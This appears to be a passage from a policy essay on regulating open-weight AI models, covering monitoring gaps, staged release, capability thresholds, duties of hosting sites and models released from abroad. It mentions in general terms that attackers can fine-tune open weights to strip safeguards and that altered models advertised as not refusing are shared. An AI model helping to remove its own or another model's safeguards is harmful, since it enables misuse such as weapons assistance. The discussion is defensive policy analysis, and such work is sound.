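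The problem is worse because nobody monitors what people ask a private copy of the model, so the developer cannot suspend a suspicious user or alert the police. Regulators also lose evidence of how often people attempt this kind of misuse, which they would need to decide whether the next open release is safe.

These arguments justify deciding on open release separately and by a stricter standard, but not banning all open weights, since most published models are too weak to help much with a weapon. For models between these and the clearly dangerous ones, the fact that release can't be undone should count for less if an equally dangerous model is already available to download.

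### Staged release, thresholds and hosting sites

Mistral's preview shows how to make staged release more useful. The developer should stop training the model before the preview starts, so that the evidence is about the version it will publish. It should also decide beforehand which findings would delay publication. If the developer learns that the model could make attacks easier and changes nothing, the preview mostly serves marketing and fixes some bugs.

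Testers with hosted access also can't see what happens when attackers change the weights. The developer needs to run a worst-case fine-tuning test at the same time, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss, or give the weights to a few secure outside laboratories.

A threshold for open release would make the decision depend less on the developer's judgement. For example, a regulator could let a company host a model that gives novices serious help with biology if its safeguards pass a demanding test, but let it publish the weights only if even a maliciously fine-tuned version gives little help. The test for publishing is stricter because users can remove an open model's safeguards, and it would not restrict most open models. The regulator would have to base the threshold on tested abilities. Training compute is too crude a measure, as Ergo and SB 53 show, although it can help a regulator decide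 which models to test.

Sites that host models could help reduce misuse. NIST suggests that they adopt terms of service that reduce it, and that they monitor and report evidence of it. A site could remove altered models that are advertised as not refusing requests, or limit them to verified researchers, who have good reasons to use them. Removing ready-made versions from popular sites would probably do some good, because the novice in the biology scenarios lacks the skill to make a private version or find a copy elsewhere, as a skilled attacker would.

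Such duties may fit companies that run open models for customers even better. Few people can run a model of Ergo's size at home, so most will use it through a hosting service, which can filter and monitor much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Amazon and Mistral already require contracts with many of these services for commercial reasons, and could add safety conditions to those contracts. This approach is weakest for rented hardware, because someone who rents a server and loads the weights privately looks much like any other customer. Smaller models can also be run without a hosting service, since they need no special hardware.

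### When the weights come from abroad

If the United States had blocked Ergo in December, an American criminal could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Kimi scores 47 on an independent index that Cornelißen cites, compared with 38 for Ergo. The block would have reduced risk only for tasks at which Ergo is better or easier to use. It would also have pushed law-abiding businesses that want a private model towards a developer whose safety testing they know less about.

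Restricting open-weight release matters more when a model is well ahead of everything available to download. Open-weight models take a few months to catch up at hacking, and a ban would preserve that time for defenders to repair their systems. The companies with the best models now keep them closed for commercial reasons, so a rule would matter mainly if one of them decided to release its weights.

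The EU's rules also bind foreign developers, so the Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw a model from Europe, fine the company, and perhaps persuade large hosting sites to block the download there. It could not recover copies that people had already made, and it might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe. China's filing rules don't cover weights that a foreigner downloads, because they apply to services offered to the public in China.

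Governments could respond by restricting only models that exceed the best one already available anywhere, in line with Commitment 6 and the old American export rule. But that limit would keep rising, and the developer least worried about misuse would in effect set it for everyone. To keep the limit fixed, the main countries that produce open models, including China, would have to agree on it.
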